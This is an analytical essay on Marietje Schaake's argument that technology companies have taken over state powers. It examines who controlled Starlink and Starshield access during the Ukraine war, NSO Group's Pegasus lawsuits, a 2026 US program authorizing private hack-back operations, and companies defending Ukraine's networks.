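# Marietje Schaake on technology companies as geopolitical actors, from Starlink to cyberwar

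## Schaake's argument that companies have taken over powers of the state

Marietje Schaake is a Dutch technology policy writer and former politician. She argues that private technology companies now make decisions about intelligence, security and war that used to belong to states. She says they do so without a democratic mandate, meaning authority that voters or the law grant and can withdraw. She calls this shift of power the "tech coup" and describes it in her book *The Tech Coup* (Princeton University Press, September 2024) and in "Big Tech's Coup", an essay adapted from the book that the magazine Foreign Affairs published the same month.

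Schaake was a member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019, where she worked on trade, foreign and technology policy, according to ProMarket's profile *Marietje Schaake*. She then joined Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center and its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). She has also written a column for the Financial Times and served on the executive committee of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI.

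Schaake's interest in the subject began with exports of surveillance technology. She opens the book with Ali, an Iranian protester whom she met in Turkey in early 2010. Ali had gone into hiding after the protests over Iran's 2009 election. He phoned his mother to say he was safe, a monitoring network picked up the signal, and the authorities arrested him soon afterwards. Nokia-Siemens Networks, a European company, admitted in 2010 that it had sold phone surveillance technology to Iran. At a hearing in the European Parliament, its head of marketing argued that people who misuse such technology are responsible for doing so. Schaake thought this was obviously true but did not excuse the company. She spent the next decade trying to stop the trade in what she called "digital arms", and she worked on an EU law to curb spyware exports to known human rights violators. Her early work dealt with companies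 that equipped repressive states, while her later argument is that companies also make decisions of their own.

### The steps of the argument

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Some powers belong to the state alone, among them breaking into people's communications to gather intelligence, using force, and deciding whether to join a foreign conflict.
2. Digital technology gives companies the means to exercise these powers.
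3. The checks that bind a democratic state when it uses them do not bind the companies.
4. Governments let this happen, by handing work to companies and by failing to legislate.
5. The public therefore loses its say over matters that are its own, and democracy is worse off even when the company decides well.

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its claim to a monopoly on legitimate violence. In *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of "War as a Service"*, Barrett-Taylor and Ford (2025) describe that monopoly as eroding, apparently with the state's own consent. Schaake's argument covers more state powers than the use of force. In *The Tech Coup* (2024), a Stanford HAI interview with the same title as her book, she speaks of powers that were once the "exclusive domain of the state" and gives three examples: the spyware firm NSO Group, which sells the capabilities of an intelligence service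 to anyone who can pay; companies that attack hackers across borders in the name of defending their clients; and Elon Musk deciding who in Ukraine gets Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX.

Companies mostly acquire such powers without anyone planning it. Schaake said in Radsch and Schaake (2025), *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake*, that digitization "often means privatization". When a public service or a power grid comes to depend on software, it also depends on the firms that build the software. Other firms scan it for weaknesses and defend it, and some of them now carry out offensive operations "by way of defense", she told the newsletter Futurepolis in *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check*. She made a similar point in a May 2025 position paper for the Dutch Senate, writing that companies gather intelligence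 and defend critical infrastructure that they also build. According to the book, when something fails, the same companies reply that national security is the government's job.

"Tech on the Front Lines" is the chapter of the book that deals most directly with war. Its case studies are the war in Ukraine and Kenya's elections, according to *The Tech Coup: Technology Must Serve Democracy* (2024), a review by a friend of Schaake's who was once chief technology officer of The New York Times. The Kenyan case differs from the Ukrainian one. In Kenya's 2017 election, voting technology from the French company Safran failed, a court annulled the result, and mistrust of the political process spread. But Safran did not decide anything about who should govern Kenya. The case is good evidence that a democracy can depend dangerously on a foreign supplier, and weaker evidence that the supplier took over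 a power of the state. Schaake herself, speaking to Futurepolis, laid much of the blame on democratic states, because France and the EU say they want free elections but did not make sure that a French company acted accordingly.

Schaake calls her book "as much, if not more" a critique of governments as of technology companies. In a passage read out on the *Capitalisn't* podcast episode *Can Democracy Coexist With Big Tech?*, she sums up American technology policy from Clinton to Biden as deference and "abdication of responsibility". In her account, governments have neglected some responsibilities and found it convenient to leave others to companies. She told Stanford HAI that in many places the police may not hack a suspect's phone, so they hire a company to do it and can then say that they do not hack. In her example from war, the United States ruled out sending troops to Ukraine while continuing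 its offensive activities in cyberspace. She attributes this to a legal gray zone, since nobody has brought the rules for digital operations up to the standard of the rules for physical ones.

"Coup" is therefore a slightly odd word, because a coup normally takes power from a government that wants to keep it, and here governments gave much of it away. Schaake uses the word to cover both a "power grab" and "outsourcing", and who is to blame in a given case depends partly on which of the two happened.

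### Why a good decision can still do harm

Luigi Zingales, an economist and co-host of Capitalisn't, challenged the last step of Schaake's argument by asking what guarantee there is that democratic intervention leaves people better off. Elected politicians make bad decisions too, he said, citing American restrictions on stem-cell research. Schaake answered that there is no guarantee. But if a publicly mandated institution makes a bad rule, she argued, voters know how to get it reversed, and they have no comparable way to reverse a company's decision. On this view, even when a company uses its power wisely, it makes a decision that the public can't revisit.

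I find no reason in the exchange to think this settles the matter.

 

A parliament can amend a data protection law that works badly, but it cannot undo a military decision after the operation. In war, voters in a democracy can mostly just choose the decision-makers and dismiss them later. Companies can also be corrected, since legislatures can regulate them and customers can leave if another supplier exists. The gap in accountability that Schaake describes between states and companies is therefore one of degree, and it is widest where there is neither a law nor a rival supplier.

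Zingales also worried that giving governments more control over technology might make things worse, because governments can put people in prison and companies cannot. Schaake replied that regulation can bind governments as well as firms, as data protection law does. Zingales told his co-host afterwards that her answers on democracy's own failings had not persuaded him. Her comparison assumes a state with working courts and elections, and it is much weaker when applied to a state without them.

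The emphasis on correction also explains why the size of a company matters so little to her. In Hendrix (2024), *Resisting the Tech Coup*, she defines the coup as democratic governments' loss of power to an "ecosystem" of companies, bigger and smaller. NSO and Clearview AI are both small, and Clearview scraped billions of faces from the internet for its facial recognition software before any public body had considered whether it should. Antitrust law, which deals with market power, would hardly affect either company. Schaake does not object to breaking up large firms, but her complaint is about legitimacy as well as power, and a smaller firm with the same discretion would have no better claim to it.

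### Bremmer and Csernatoni

Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, reached a similar diagnosis three years earlier. In Bremmer (2021), *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, he called the world "technopolar" and described big technology companies as geopolitical actors, meaning that their own decisions change the course of wars or relations between states. He agrees with Schaake that such decisions lack public accountability, but his thesis is mainly about who is strongest. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, it concerns a handful of very large companies that compete with states for influence. A critic can attack it by showing that states still win, and the title of World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* suggests this line of criticism. Schaake's thesis would survive it, because Clearview made its decision first even though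 the United States is far stronger.

Bremmer and Schaake also disagree about what states can do. Bremmer, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, doubts that any government can move fast enough to rein in the companies building advanced AI. Schaake, in *Marietje Schaake Says More…*, an interview with Project Syndicate, calls the idea that the state cannot govern the digital realm "absurd". She rejects China's system as a model but cites it as evidence of how much a state can do when it asserts itself.

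By 2025 Bremmer's and Schaake's views had moved closer together. Bremmer described a fusion of state and corporate power in the United States, and pointed to Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump return to office and then gained wide authority inside the federal government. Schaake told Radsch that the companies' alliances with the administration had become explicit. In a passage quoted in GCN Press' *Should We Regulate Big Tech?*, she even doubts that "coup" covers the full extent of what is happening. The simple version of her thesis, in which companies take power from governments, fits this case poorly, because an elected president who hands power to an executive gives that executive a mandate of a sort. Schaake answers that the merger of politics and business interests sidesteps the rule of law, which shifts her objection from who holds the power to whether anything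 restrains it.

A third description comes from Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe. Csernatoni (2025), *Corporate Geopolitics*, describes sovereignty as taking a "hybrid form" in which states still legislate but often govern through corporate intermediaries. Like Schaake, she sees a challenge to democratic consent and accountability as well as to state power, but she disagrees with Schaake about how governments should treat the companies. Csernatoni wants doctrines for dealing with "corporate sovereigns", like those that states once devised for armed groups and private military firms, and structured partnerships that settle in advance when a company may provide or withdraw a critical service. This approach would be useful in a crisis, but it also treats the company as a party to negotiate with, and Schaake told Albergotti (2024), in *Former European Parliament member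 and tech critic talks AI*, that a government asking companies what to do next illustrates the tech coup.

### Chartered companies and arms makers

Private companies held powers of war long before the internet. Apolitical recounts that the British East India Company collected taxes, administered justice, annexed territory and had an army that eventually outnumbered Britain's own. Private manufacturers have also armed states for centuries.

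Schaake has answered versions of this question, though her answers deal with modern industries rather than chartered companies or arms makers. She told Project Syndicate that technology companies have amassed unprecedented data, computing power, capital and talent, and play an unprecedented variety of critical roles. Their products are also opaque, ever-changing and, in the case of AI, unpredictable, which makes the firms hard to regulate. A year later she added that the role of the largest firms, once confined to a sector, had become "foundational" to society.

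"Unprecedented" is hard to defend if it refers to power over people's lives, since the East India Company ruled Bengal. It is easier to defend on two narrower points. The East India Company acted under a charter from the Crown, and Parliament supervised it by statute and ended its rule in 1858. The people of Bengal had no vote in this, but it was clear in London who had authorized the company and who could dismiss it. A technology company usually has commercial licenses and contracts, which may contain little about war. A company that runs a network or a software service can also change or withdraw it in the middle of a battle, whereas a maker of artillery shells cannot control where they land after selling them. The history also gives Schaake's argument some support, because Parliament took the company's powers back once it chose to.

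### Three questions for a particular case

Schaake told Hendrix that there is too little discussion of who gets to decide, where a company gets the legitimacy to decide, and where accountability lies. For a particular event, this means asking who made the decision, under what authority, and who could have overruled it.

A company's authority to make a decision might come from a law, a contract, a government order or only its own terms of service. Asking who could have overruled the decision is a stricter test than asking who was accountable for it. A court can hold a company accountable by penalizing it years later, but in a war it matters whether anyone could have changed the decision in time.

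It can be hard to establish what was decided and who decided it. Csernatoni writes that Musk declined to maintain Starlink service for a Ukrainian drone mission, while Bremmer writes that he refused to extend it to Crimea. Withdrawing a service is a different decision from declining to expand it. Governments may also have given instructions that the public never saw. If they did, the company took no power from the state, and Schaake's other complaint, that officials hide behind companies, applies instead.

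## How access to Starlink in Ukraine is controlled, and by whom

Schaake's battlefield example is Musk deciding who in Ukraine gets Starlink. SpaceX sells Starlink to the general public. Customers buy a small dish, called a terminal, that connects to the internet through the company's satellites. SpaceX also offers Starshield, a version for governments and armed forces that uses much of the same network. Ukraine's forces say they rely on both. The two services have different rules and, at least formally, different people in charge, so it matters which one a given restriction affected.

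### The means of control

Geofencing means switching the service on or off according to where the terminal is. The network needs a terminal's position to serve it, so SpaceX can cover one district and leave the next without a signal. A government can use sanctions law or a contract to tell SpaceX where the boundary should run, but only SpaceX can put it into effect.

Ukraine and SpaceX share control of a second mechanism, the list of approved terminals. Under rules in force since February 2, 2026, a Starlink terminal anywhere in Ukraine works only if its identifiers are on the list, as Khimich (2026) explains in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*. The government compiles the list, and SpaceX admits or blocks terminals based on it. Civilians register at post offices and service centers, while businesses, the army and the security services register through separate channels.

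A speed limit disconnects any terminal that moves faster than a set threshold. It doesn't affect a command post and has little effect on a truck, but it can make a fast drone useless. Ordinary Starlink terminals work on drones at up to 160 km/h (about 100 mph), according to a Ukrainian military source in Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026), and operators use Starshield for faster missions. Khimich says Ukraine introduced speed restrictions alongside the list. But SpaceX runs the network that enforces them and could presumably tighten or lift them without asking Kyiv.

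The last means of control is legal. SpaceX writes the terms of use for commercial Starlink, under which the service is "not designed or intended" for offensive or defensive weaponry, as quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*. Musk, however, said the commercial service is for "civilian or defensive use". His version allows a drone that shoots down other drones, but the written terms seem not to. Ukrainian forces had also guided drones with Starlink for years, and because SpaceX left the rule unenforced for so long, it has a good deal of freedom to decide when a violation has occurred.

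Governments that pay for Starlink can have their own contracts. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defense commissioner, warned that Starlink could lose trust if it breaks contracts that European countries pay for (Vivdych, 2026, *EU defense commissioner*). A customer can sue over a broken contract or switch to another provider, but neither remedy would reconnect a drone in flight.

### Activation, Crimea and Kherson in 2022

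On February 26, 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink service. Musk replied within hours that it was active. Musk made the decision, but Ukraine's government had requested the service and could have withdrawn the request, so this is a weak example of a company taking over a power of the state. But the tweets did not specify where the service would be available, or who could end it and for what reason.

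Those questions came up in September 2022, when Ukraine sent sea drones against the Russian fleet at Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast during the attack. Isaacson then corrected himself, saying that coverage there had never been on, that the Ukrainians had thought it was, and that Musk had refused their request to enable it. Accounts of the episode still differ because of this correction.

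Musk first said that he had not wanted SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He later added that US sanctions barred the company from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn the service on. If so, his authority to refuse came partly from American law, and the president could have overruled him. The two explanations are compatible, but only the first is a judgment about how the war should go, and Musk made it without a public mandate, whatever the sanctions required.

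Kherson is the more serious case, if the reporting is right. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory there. At least 100 terminals reportedly lost their connection. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. Musk had written in March 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, however much he disagreed with Ukraine's policy.

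According to Reuters, SpaceX cut off a working service to an army during an offensive. If that is right, Musk made the decision, no publicly known law or government order authorized it, and Ukrainian commanders could not reverse it. The US government might have been able to, but only if it had learned of the decision. Reuters' account relies on three unnamed people, and the company denies it. That is enough evidence to take the episode seriously, but I would not rest Schaake's whole argument on it.

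### The approved list of 2026

By the end of 2023 Russian forces were also using Starlink, though at first only for communications from fixed positions. In December 2025, according to Khimich, they began using it on a large scale to guide drones, and on January 26, 2026, a Starlink-controlled drone circled over Kyiv for several hours. Ukraine responded with the list of approved terminals, which cut off the Russian users whose terminals were not on it.

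Schaake's example needs an update. Since February 2026, Ukraine's elected government has decided which commercial terminals may connect in the country, and SpaceX has enforced that decision. SpaceX can still decide what a connected terminal can do. Ukraine's control over access also depends on the company's cooperation, because its list of approved terminals would have no effect if SpaceX declined to enforce it.

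The list also failed to keep out every Russian user. A Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. Khimich sees this as a problem with the product itself, since a company that sells mass-market satellite internet to civilians cannot reliably stop hostile users from using it for military purposes. The choices are to restrict civilian sales or accept some abuse. Regulators ordinarily handle such choices, but Ukraine had to do so during a war.

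### The Starshield restrictions of October 2026

The largest dispute began overnight into October 14, 2026, when Ukrainian units found that Starshield terminals were losing their connection while moving. According to the timeline in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the terminals dropped out at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. One corps cancelled missions because drones that had to fly slowly were harder to launch and easier for Russian air defenses to hit. An officer in charge of medium-range strikes called the speed cap "comparable to a nuclear strike against us".

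A defense ministry source told The Record that mobile connections improved within a day or so, but the formal limit of 160 km/h stayed in place (*Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*). The limit was still too low for interceptors chasing jet-powered drones at 400 km/h. President Volodymyr Zelensky later said the restrictions had grounded 2,000 interceptor drones paid for by European countries, according to NV's *Starlink velocity caps grounded 2,000 Bars interceptor drones* (2026). On October 24, he announced that Starlink and Starshield had returned to their earlier speeds.

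The Starshield problems in Ukraine look like the result of a rule that applied to one service in one country. Ukraine drove vehicles with Starshield terminals into other European countries to test them, and Zelensky said the terminals worked normally there. Ordinary Starlink terminals kept working in Ukraine, according to Serhii Sternenko, a former defense ministry adviser cited in NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026). A broken satellite or a faulty batch of dishes would not produce this pattern.

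Somebody could still have applied such a rule by mistake. The cap matched the limit that ordinary Starlink terminals on Ukrainian drones already had, so a software error that treated military terminals as commercial ones might have caused it. I find this less likely than a deliberate limit, mainly because the cap came back in November at the same speed. But we can't tell from the terminals' behavior who ordered the cap.

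**The case for a White House order.** Musk wrote on X that Starshield systems are "owned and controlled by the US government" and that limits on them "are decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS". On October 15 Reuters reported, citing two US officials and a Western official, that the order had come from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). The officials said that Defense Department leaders had received a message that Starshield for the Ukrainian military needed to be slowed, but they did not identify who made the decision. A senior Ukrainian official said that Kyiv had called Washington for an explanation and learned that it was a White House decision.

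The administration also had a motive to limit Starshield, because President Donald Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. He blamed these attacks for high energy prices ahead of the November midterm elections. On October 9, five days before the cap, his envoys told Ukrainian officials in Miami that the administration was frustrated with the continued strikes. American officials had also threatened to stop sharing intelligence about Russian missile launches. A limit on Starshield would fit this pressure campaign well, but that doesn't prove the administration ordered it.

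The denials varied in scope. A senior US official told Reuters that the president had never made such a request, but the White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether anyone else there had. Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further, saying that nobody in the White House had ordered a slowdown, according to UNN's *Ukraine does not have access to Starshield* (2026). A few days later in Mumbai he said, "There was no foreknowledge", as quoted in Governance Now's *Rubio denies US foreknowledge of Starlink restrictions in Ukraine* (2026). But he also said that he was unaware of any conversations between the White House and Musk, and that any such talks would be "irrelevant", according to a Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Starlink Access in Ukraine a Decision For Musk, Not White House* (2026). If he did not know whether those conversations took place, he was poorly placed to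 rule out anything said in them.

People familiar with the matter told CBS News that a decision by Musk had led to the restrictions (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). The Wall Street Journal reported something similar, and The Telegraph wrote that Musk had personally initiated them. These accounts do not necessarily contradict Reuters' account, because Musk could have proposed the cap and someone in the White House passed on the order. A senior source told The Telegraph that Musk and Trump "were both in it", but both men denied ordering the limits.

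Musk and Rubio each described the service in a way that put the other side in charge. Musk was talking about Starshield, which he says the government controls. Rubio said that Ukraine had no access to Starshield and had asked for it in order to strike deep inside Russia. He said Ukraine was using Starlink under a private commercial contract that determined the speeds, as Ramos (2026) relays in *Rubio States Starlink Access in Ukraine is Musk's Decision*. Rubio's description is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's reports of Starshield failures, the message that Reuters' sources described, or Musk's own words. If Rubio is right, however, the cap would be a matter for SpaceX alone.

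On October 24 Musk partly changed his account. He wrote that Ukraine had broken the terms of commercial Starlink by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the week before. CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* treats the post as an admission that SpaceX had throttled Starlink. Musk repeated that the US government controlled Starshield and that "what they decide to do is up to them" (DeCamp, 2026, *Musk Says Ukraine Violated Starlink Terms of Service*). Ukrainian officials disputed that Ukraine had violated the terms, according to Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026).

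Musk has taken responsibility for restricting the civilian service, which he did by applying his company's terms to a country's conduct of a war. This closely fits Schaake's example. But his statement does not explain the cap on Starshield, which had been Ukraine's main complaint.

On November 12 Zelensky said the 161 km/h limit was back along the whole front line and over Russian-occupied territory. The military had concluded that the problems were "not random errors but systematic speed restrictions", according to Kurunç's *Zelensky Says Starshield Speed Cap Returns Across Ukraine Front* (2026). Senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times they believed the cap was meant to pressure Kyiv during talks with Russia, held in Abu Dhabi on November 10 and 11. SpaceX said it had made no change, according to News Made Clear's *Zelenskyy says Starshield problems are letting Russian drones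 strike Ukraine* (2026).

The matter was still unsettled on December 2, when Vivdych (2026) reported in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that NATO could not tell who was responsible and that SpaceX, according to Kyiv, had cited a technical issue. Musk maintained that he had restricted only Starlink. Zelensky said that the cap over occupied land still kept interceptors from catching jet-powered drones. A technical issue is an odd explanation for a limit that appeared twice at exactly 100 mph, though it is consistent with SpaceX's claim that it changed nothing.

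For Starshield, the first of the three questions has no agreed answer, and the other two depend on it. If the White House gave the order, the authority was presumably the government's control over a military service, and the president could have reversed it. If Musk acted alone, his authority is unclear, since he says the service is not his to limit. An official inquiry might have resolved this. Kurunç reports that a bipartisan group of senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the October slowdown, but the inspector general refused.

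Schaake does not appear to have commented publicly on the events of 2026. Applying her questions to those events therefore extends her argument, and she might weigh the evidence differently.

### How independent SpaceX is

The US government's influence over SpaceX is a good reason to doubt that the company is a power in its own right. The government licenses SpaceX's satellites and use of radio spectrum. The Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer, has spent billions of dollars on Starlink and Starshield, and has bought dedicated Starshield satellites. Sanctions law may have kept Starlink off in Crimea. If Reuters' sources are right about October 2026, officials decided to slow Ukraine's drones and SpaceX merely complied. On this view, Musk looks like a powerful contractor, and stories about his personal choices distract from decisions made in Washington.

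The objection is strongest for Starshield. The restoration in October also lends it some support, because Zelensky thanked members of Congress, the State Department and the president for their help, which suggests that American politicians had some influence over the network. But they could have helped by persuading Musk, so Zelensky's thanks do not show who had imposed the cap.

The claim that the US government is in control is much less convincing for the commercial service. Rubio, speaking for that government, said that access to Starlink was Musk's decision. When Musk said that SpaceX had closed the loophole, he cited the company's terms of use rather than a government order. Washington probably has the legal means to overrule him, but that does little for Ukraine when the officials who hold this power say the decision is not theirs.

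Paying for the service also gave governments limited control over it. Poland has paid for many of Ukraine's terminals, which its foreign minister said in 2025 cost about $50 million a year. The EU called the reports that Musk had ordered the slowdown worrying and demanded full service for Ukraine (Pejakovic, 2026, *EU verlangt von SpaceX volle Starlink-Dienste für Ukraine*). Service returned three days later, though nothing shows that the demand was the reason. While the European governments could cite a contract and complain, the American government had a channel through which, according to Reuters, it could have the network slowed.

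Even if the objection is right and the White House gave the order, most of the problem remains. The American state would have used the company's network to put pressure on an ally, and the network's private ownership would have helped officials deny it. A secret order would be an especially serious case of officials hiding behind a company. American voters could at least punish the president if they learned he was responsible. Ukrainians could vote out neither Trump nor Musk, so for them the two explanations differ mainly in whom they would have to appeal to.

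A rival supplier would give Ukraine an alternative to Starlink, which no inquiry in Washington can do. Kubilius said that Ukraine should get access from 2027 to GOVSATCOM, the EU's shared satellite service for governments. He rates it below IRIS², the satellite network that the EU is still planning.

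## Private companies in cyber conflict

SpaceX affects the war in Ukraine by running a network that soldiers use. Other companies take part in conflicts by breaking into computers or defending them. Schaake wrote about these companies in "The Lawless Realm", a 2020 Foreign Affairs essay published four years before her book. She argued that states had lost their monopoly on the use of force as digitization advanced and cyberweapons spread. She wrote that public authorities could not inspect the software that ran hospitals and power grids, and that national security agencies often had to rely on commercial data.

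### Selling spyware

Commercial spyware is software that private firms sell for secretly breaking into phones and computers. The best-known example is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. It can infect a phone without the owner opening a file or following a link. In May 2019, NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calling to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026). Encryption is little help against such spyware because it protects messages as they travel between phones, while whoever controls the spyware can read them on the phone itself.

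A government can buy NSO's Pegasus instead of employing specialists to find software flaws and write spyware, which is why Schaake says the buyer acquires the capabilities of an intelligence service. In her Stanford HAI interview, *The Tech Coup*, she listed political opponents, judges, journalists and business competitors among the possible targets. Her 2020 essay gives an estimate that 45 countries were using Pegasus, including democracies such as Mexico and Spain.

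Schaake's claim that anyone with enough money can buy Pegasus probably goes too far. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, and Israel licenses its exports. Most of the customers are therefore states, which already claimed the authority to spy and lacked only the means. Pegasus gives more states the powers of an intelligence service, rather than transferring those powers to a company. But NSO decides whom to supply, and it stays involved after the sale. The court in WhatsApp's case against NSO found that an NSO server had sent messages through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times in May 2019.

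Schaake's essay also discusses DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates that hired former intelligence officials from the US National Security Agency and the Israeli military. Schaake thought this amounted to a private intelligence service and made it hard to tell the company's actions from a state's. She also describes AREA, an Italian company that sold Syria's government a system for searching Facebook posts, text messages and phone calls for key words and for links between people. Schaake writes that the authorities then rounded up dissidents, and that torture and deaths followed. But Syrian officials chose whom to arrest, so the case resembles that of Nokia-Siemens in Iran. AREA's sale is a good argument for export controls, but it is little evidence that companies are making a state's decisions.

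WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO in October 2019. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and Californian computer crime laws as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages in May 2025. In October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, which brought the final judgment to $4,447,190, the figure in Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users.

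NSO appealed and asked Hamilton to suspend the ban in the meantime. According to CyberScoop, NSO argued, among other things, that the ban would keep the US government from using its products. Hamilton refused in December 2025, partly because NSO had not shown that it was likely to win. In May 2026, the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups filed a brief in the appeals court supporting the ban (CPJ, 2026).

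In June 2026 WhatsApp told Hamilton that NSO was violating the ban and asked her to hold NSO in contempt. Its evidence came from one Meta investigator, who had found 23 new accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. Meta would not disclose exactly how he had recognized them, because spyware makers could use the details to avoid detection. On October 16 Hamilton denied the request, writing that WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She ruled only that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation, not that NSO had obeyed the ban. WhatsApp has won its case so far, but it may have to disclose its detection methods to enforce the ban. Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar concern.

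People whose phones NSO's customers hacked have done worse in court. Carlos Dada and his colleagues at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, suffered at least 226 Pegasus attacks between June 2020 and November 2021. They asked a California court to make NSO name the client behind the attacks. A judge dismissed their suit on September 30, 2026, finding that they had not established jurisdiction in California (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). Their lawyers intend to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

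Schaake wrote in 2020 that private companies and courts should not be left to decide whether such products are legitimate. The two lawsuits support her view. A wealthy company with servers in California won a judgment after five years, but the journalists still haven't learned from NSO who was spying on them.

### Hacking back

Hacking back means entering an attacker's systems in response to an attack. A company detects an intrusion in its own network, traces the traffic to another machine, tries to work out who controls that machine, and then enters it to gather information or disable it. The company can be fairly sure of what happened on its own network, but it must largely infer who the attacker is.

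Attackers often work through hijacked computers. A company that strikes back may disable a machine belonging to a clinic that knows nothing about the attack, which would harm the clinic's patients. Attackers also leave false clues to shift the blame onto others, a practice that Schaake's 2020 essay describes as common. Even if the company identifies the culprits correctly, they may be criminals with protectors in a foreign government. That government might treat the company's intrusion as an attack by the company's home state and retaliate. The main reason to worry about what Schaake calls "offense as defense" is that a company acting for one client can endanger a whole country.

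In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime, even when a company is responding to an attack. Nikita Shah and Emily Harding note in CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit uses legal means to dismantle criminals' infrastructure, and that private firms have long worked on offensive operations under federal contracts. Companies that break into foreign systems on their own initiative have usually lacked the legal protection of such a contract.

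The Trump administration's March 2026 cyber strategy promised to "unleash the private sector", according to Paul Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage*. On August 12, President Trump signed a memorandum creating a program that lets vetted American companies break into the systems of foreign criminal groups to spy on or disrupt them. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) describes the program as a departure from the historical ban on such hacking.

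Under the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a company collects information about threats from its clients or government agencies and proposes an operation. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, coordinate with each other, and the company needs written approval before it acts. The directors may not approve anything likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. Legally, the company acts as part of a federal law enforcement operation, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts.

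So a company is still not allowed to retaliate on its own authority. Schaake made her criticism before the memorandum existed, but her questions also apply to it. Officials authorized by the president decide whether to approve an operation, which is a clear improvement on companies acting alone. But the company still chooses which targets to propose and will often supply most of the evidence against them. It may also have a commercial agreement with the victim of the attack, which gives it a reason to propose operations that help a client.

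The rule for doubtful cases is the weakest part of the program. The memorandum excludes groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" establishes the connection. A gang that only sometimes works for Russian intelligence could therefore be a permitted target, although Shah and Harding read the memorandum as banning the pursuit of any group associated with a state. They also warn that criminal and state activity overlap extensively in Russia, and that telling them apart can take months. The presumption makes approval easier in these cases, where a mistake could provoke a foreign government. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings about escalation and attribution the day after Trump signed the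 memorandum.

The memorandum also protects bystanders unevenly. A company that finds it has exceeded an approved operation must stop and notify the government, but all the examples in the memorandum concern American people or computers. A foreign clinic has to rely on a general promise to respect the United States' international obligations.

Trump created the program without a vote in Congress. Its annual report goes to two White House officials, and some of the rules for choosing targets depend on a classified annex. Shah and Harding want the White House to agree with congressional leaders on which committees will oversee the program. Schaake raised a similar concern in 2020, when she criticized the first Trump administration for withholding from Congress a 2018 memorandum that loosened restrictions on digital weapons. The main text establishing the new program, by contrast, is public.

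### Defending Ukraine's networks

Private companies' largest known role in a cyber conflict has been defending Ukraine. Days before Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament lifted a ban on government use of cloud services, which store data on a provider's computers. This allowed Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare to help move critical government data onto their servers. The move mattered because Russia targeted data centers in the first weeks of the war.

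Emma Schroeder of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, studied why companies helped. Schroeder (2025), in *Building the digital front line*, drew on public sources, interviews with executives from companies active in Ukraine, and roundtables with companies, governments and civil society. She found that much of the early help came without a request from an allied state or payment from Ukraine. Two factors drew companies in and two held them back:

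| Factor | Effect on companies | What governments did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral clarity of the war | Encouraged help, and eased employees' reluctance to work with a military | Ukraine appealed to companies directly and praised or criticized them in public |
| Fit with the company's business | Encouraged help, through existing customers, paid contracts, better products and reputation | Ukraine fought corruption and courted technology investors |
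| Difficulty of coordination | Discouraged or wasted help, as several offices sent out the same requests | Ukraine simplified procurement, and allies later set up bodies to channel aid |
| Risk of Russian retaliation | Discouraged work close to the fighting or on Ukrainian soil | Governments helped with deliveries and offered insurance |

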